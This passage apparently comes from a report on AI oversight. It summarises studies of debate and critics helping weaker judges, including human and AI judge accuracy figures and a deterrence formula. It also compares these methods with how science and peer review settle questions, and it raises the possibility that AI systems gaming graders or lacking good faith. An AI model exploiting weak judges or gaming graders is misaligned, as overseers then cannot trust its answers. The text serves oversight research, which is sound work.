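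In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge without any training, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, an overseer could test whether the critic spots mistakes better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

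Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single AI advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

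The improvement for people is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing. When q is 2%, the earlier deterrence formula requires a penalty of about 330 times the gain for a check that is wrong 42% of the time. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also found that when similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one.

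### How science settles questions

Science has repeatedly settled questions that nobody could answer at first, without a trusted judge for the whole field. Experiments and working technology provide outcomes. Investors bet on ideas before the outcomes arrive, which rewards people early for being right. The comparable approach for AI is to train a model to forecast outcomes, then reward other models for arguments that improve its forecasts. This could provide feedback before each outcome arrives, but training the forecaster still requires some outcomes.

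Peer review is more like the graders discussed earlier in this report. Researchers whose careers depend on reviewers learn what reviewers like, and many published findings have failed to replicate. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, and some fraud has gone unnoticed for years. Review works better in mathematics, where a reader can check the steps, but reviewers can still be wrong about which results are important.

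Much of science also depends on people who want to know the answer, work on it for years and share what they find, including their failures. Research careers may partly select for such people, since the work is hard and often poorly paid. Progress in philosophy relies on them even more, because experiments seldom decide anything there and few bets could ever be settled. An overseer can't assume that AI systems have this good faith, because that is one of the things the overseer is trying to find out.
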